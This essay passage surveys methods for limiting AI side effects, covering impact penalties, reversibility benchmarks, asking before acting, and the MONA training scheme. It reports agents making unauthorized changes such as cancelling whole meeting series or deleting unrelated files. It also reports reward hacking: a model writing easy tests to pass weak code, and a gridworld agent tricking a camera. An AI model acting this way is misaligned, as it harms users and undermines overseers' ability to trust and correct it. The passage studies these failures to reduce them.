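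So the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to harm it. The researchers think political preferences might be stable in this sense, but people's views changed in the experiment on X, which makes that harder to assume. Designers also have to name the delicate part in advance. They could list users' beliefs, but not the effects of a technology the system hasn't invented yet.

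### Work that is meant to change things

People want capable AI systems to develop medicines, write software and construct buildings, all of which change the world by design. Krakovna and colleagues' scheme allows such work if its reward outweighs the penalty, but it also allows anything else with a large enough reward. In the crate example with β at 10, five extra points for the shorter route would be enough to send the crate back into the corner. A penalty is therefore least likely to stop a new option that satisfies a proxy unusually well, as syrup did for the forager.

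Reversibility is also an imperfect guide to harm. The forager could pour away the syrup and pick fresh figs tomorrow, so making syrup closes off few options. The syrup still does harm because the forager prefers it and doesn't want to go back. Turner and colleagues' penalty might work better when an invention greatly increases what a system can achieve, but for the same reason it would discourage a lot of useful research.

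*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) takes the most direct approach, confining a system to states and actions like those in its training data for as long as it runs. This makes sense for a robot that repeats a familiar task, but the same restriction might prevent a system from proposing a drug unlike any it had seen.

### Language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of relative reachability or path-specific objectives on a current language model. Relative reachability would be hard to test because it compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider impractical beyond gridworlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted Turner and colleagues' penalty by replacing the auxiliary goals with ratings from weaker models. This roughly halved a Claude model's ethical violations in a text adventure without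 reducing its reward, though a stricter setting reduced both violations and reward.

Language models do have side effects to prevent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change that the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. The test did not measure how much harm these changes would do. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a similar problem in coding agents, which may finish a job but also delete unrelated files.

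Some newer methods check only whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) gives an agent's action full credit if another action exactly reverses it, less if the agent can only partly make up for it, and none if the action uses something up for good or has effects outside the system. This is far easier to apply than comparing all possible states, but it would miss a harmful change that is easy to reverse, like the forager's syrup.

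On a computer, developers can also restore an AI system's surroundings, as they do when they restart a training environment. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) shows how the risk of irreversible damage grows without restarts. If each action has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing such damage, the chance of at least one accident is about 5% over 100 actions, 39% over 1,000 and over 99% over 10,000. Restarting every 100 actions keeps the risk in each run at about 5% and repairs any damage inside the environment, but it can't undo effects outside it, such as those of messages that users have already read.

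### Asking before doing something new

A system could also ask a person before it takes a new kind of action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) works out when an agent should ask, based on whether it can undo the action and at what cost. An invention could then change the world only after someone had considered whether the system's dispositions would still work in the changed world.

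In a smaller test on 115 office tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that a policy of seeking confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but also reduced the share of tasks they completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Agents also fail to notice when they should ask. In the main test, every model had instructions to ask about ambiguous requests, but the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of ambiguous tasks. Developers could use separate software to stop an agent before certain actions. That software needs reliable information about what each tool does, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that in a widely used standard, the labels marking a tool as read-only or destructive are only advisory.

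A new kind of action is harder to define. An agent permitted to write programs and send emails might write a program that emails a million people, though each step is of a familiar kind. A strict definition would catch this but produce many more requests for approval. If a system made 2,000 requests a day and each took five minutes to judge, it would need about 21 full-time reviewers. They might start approving requests without reading them properly.

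Reviewers could instead help shape the system during training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reward an agent only for its present step, and that reward includes a reviewer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent gets no credit for a long plan that works in a way the reviewer didn't foresee.

The experiments used situations where an agent could change how it would later be judged. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. With the new method, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests. In a gridworld, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. An agent trained to plan far ahead pushed a block in front of the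 camera and then scored twice, but an agent trained with the new method did not.

The method doesn't stop an agent from doing something bad in a single step, or from learning to persuade the reviewer that a bad step is good. It also discourages good plans that people don't understand. For example, a reviewer would probably have rejected Move 37, a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016 that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant.

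In Go, the result of the game eventually showed that the move was good. When a system proposes a plan for a new drug or a company that reviewers can't understand, even a high score may not show that the plan is good, since the score might come from a flaw in the scoring. Rejecting all such plans will lose some of the system's best ideas, but reviewers who approve plans they don't understand provide little protection.

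It may be difficult to tell when reviewers have reached this point, because they might still feel confident. Developers could mix in deliberately flawed plans and count how many of the flaws reviewers catch. A falling rate would be a clear warning, but a steady rate would be less reassuring because people can plant only the kinds of flaws they already understand.
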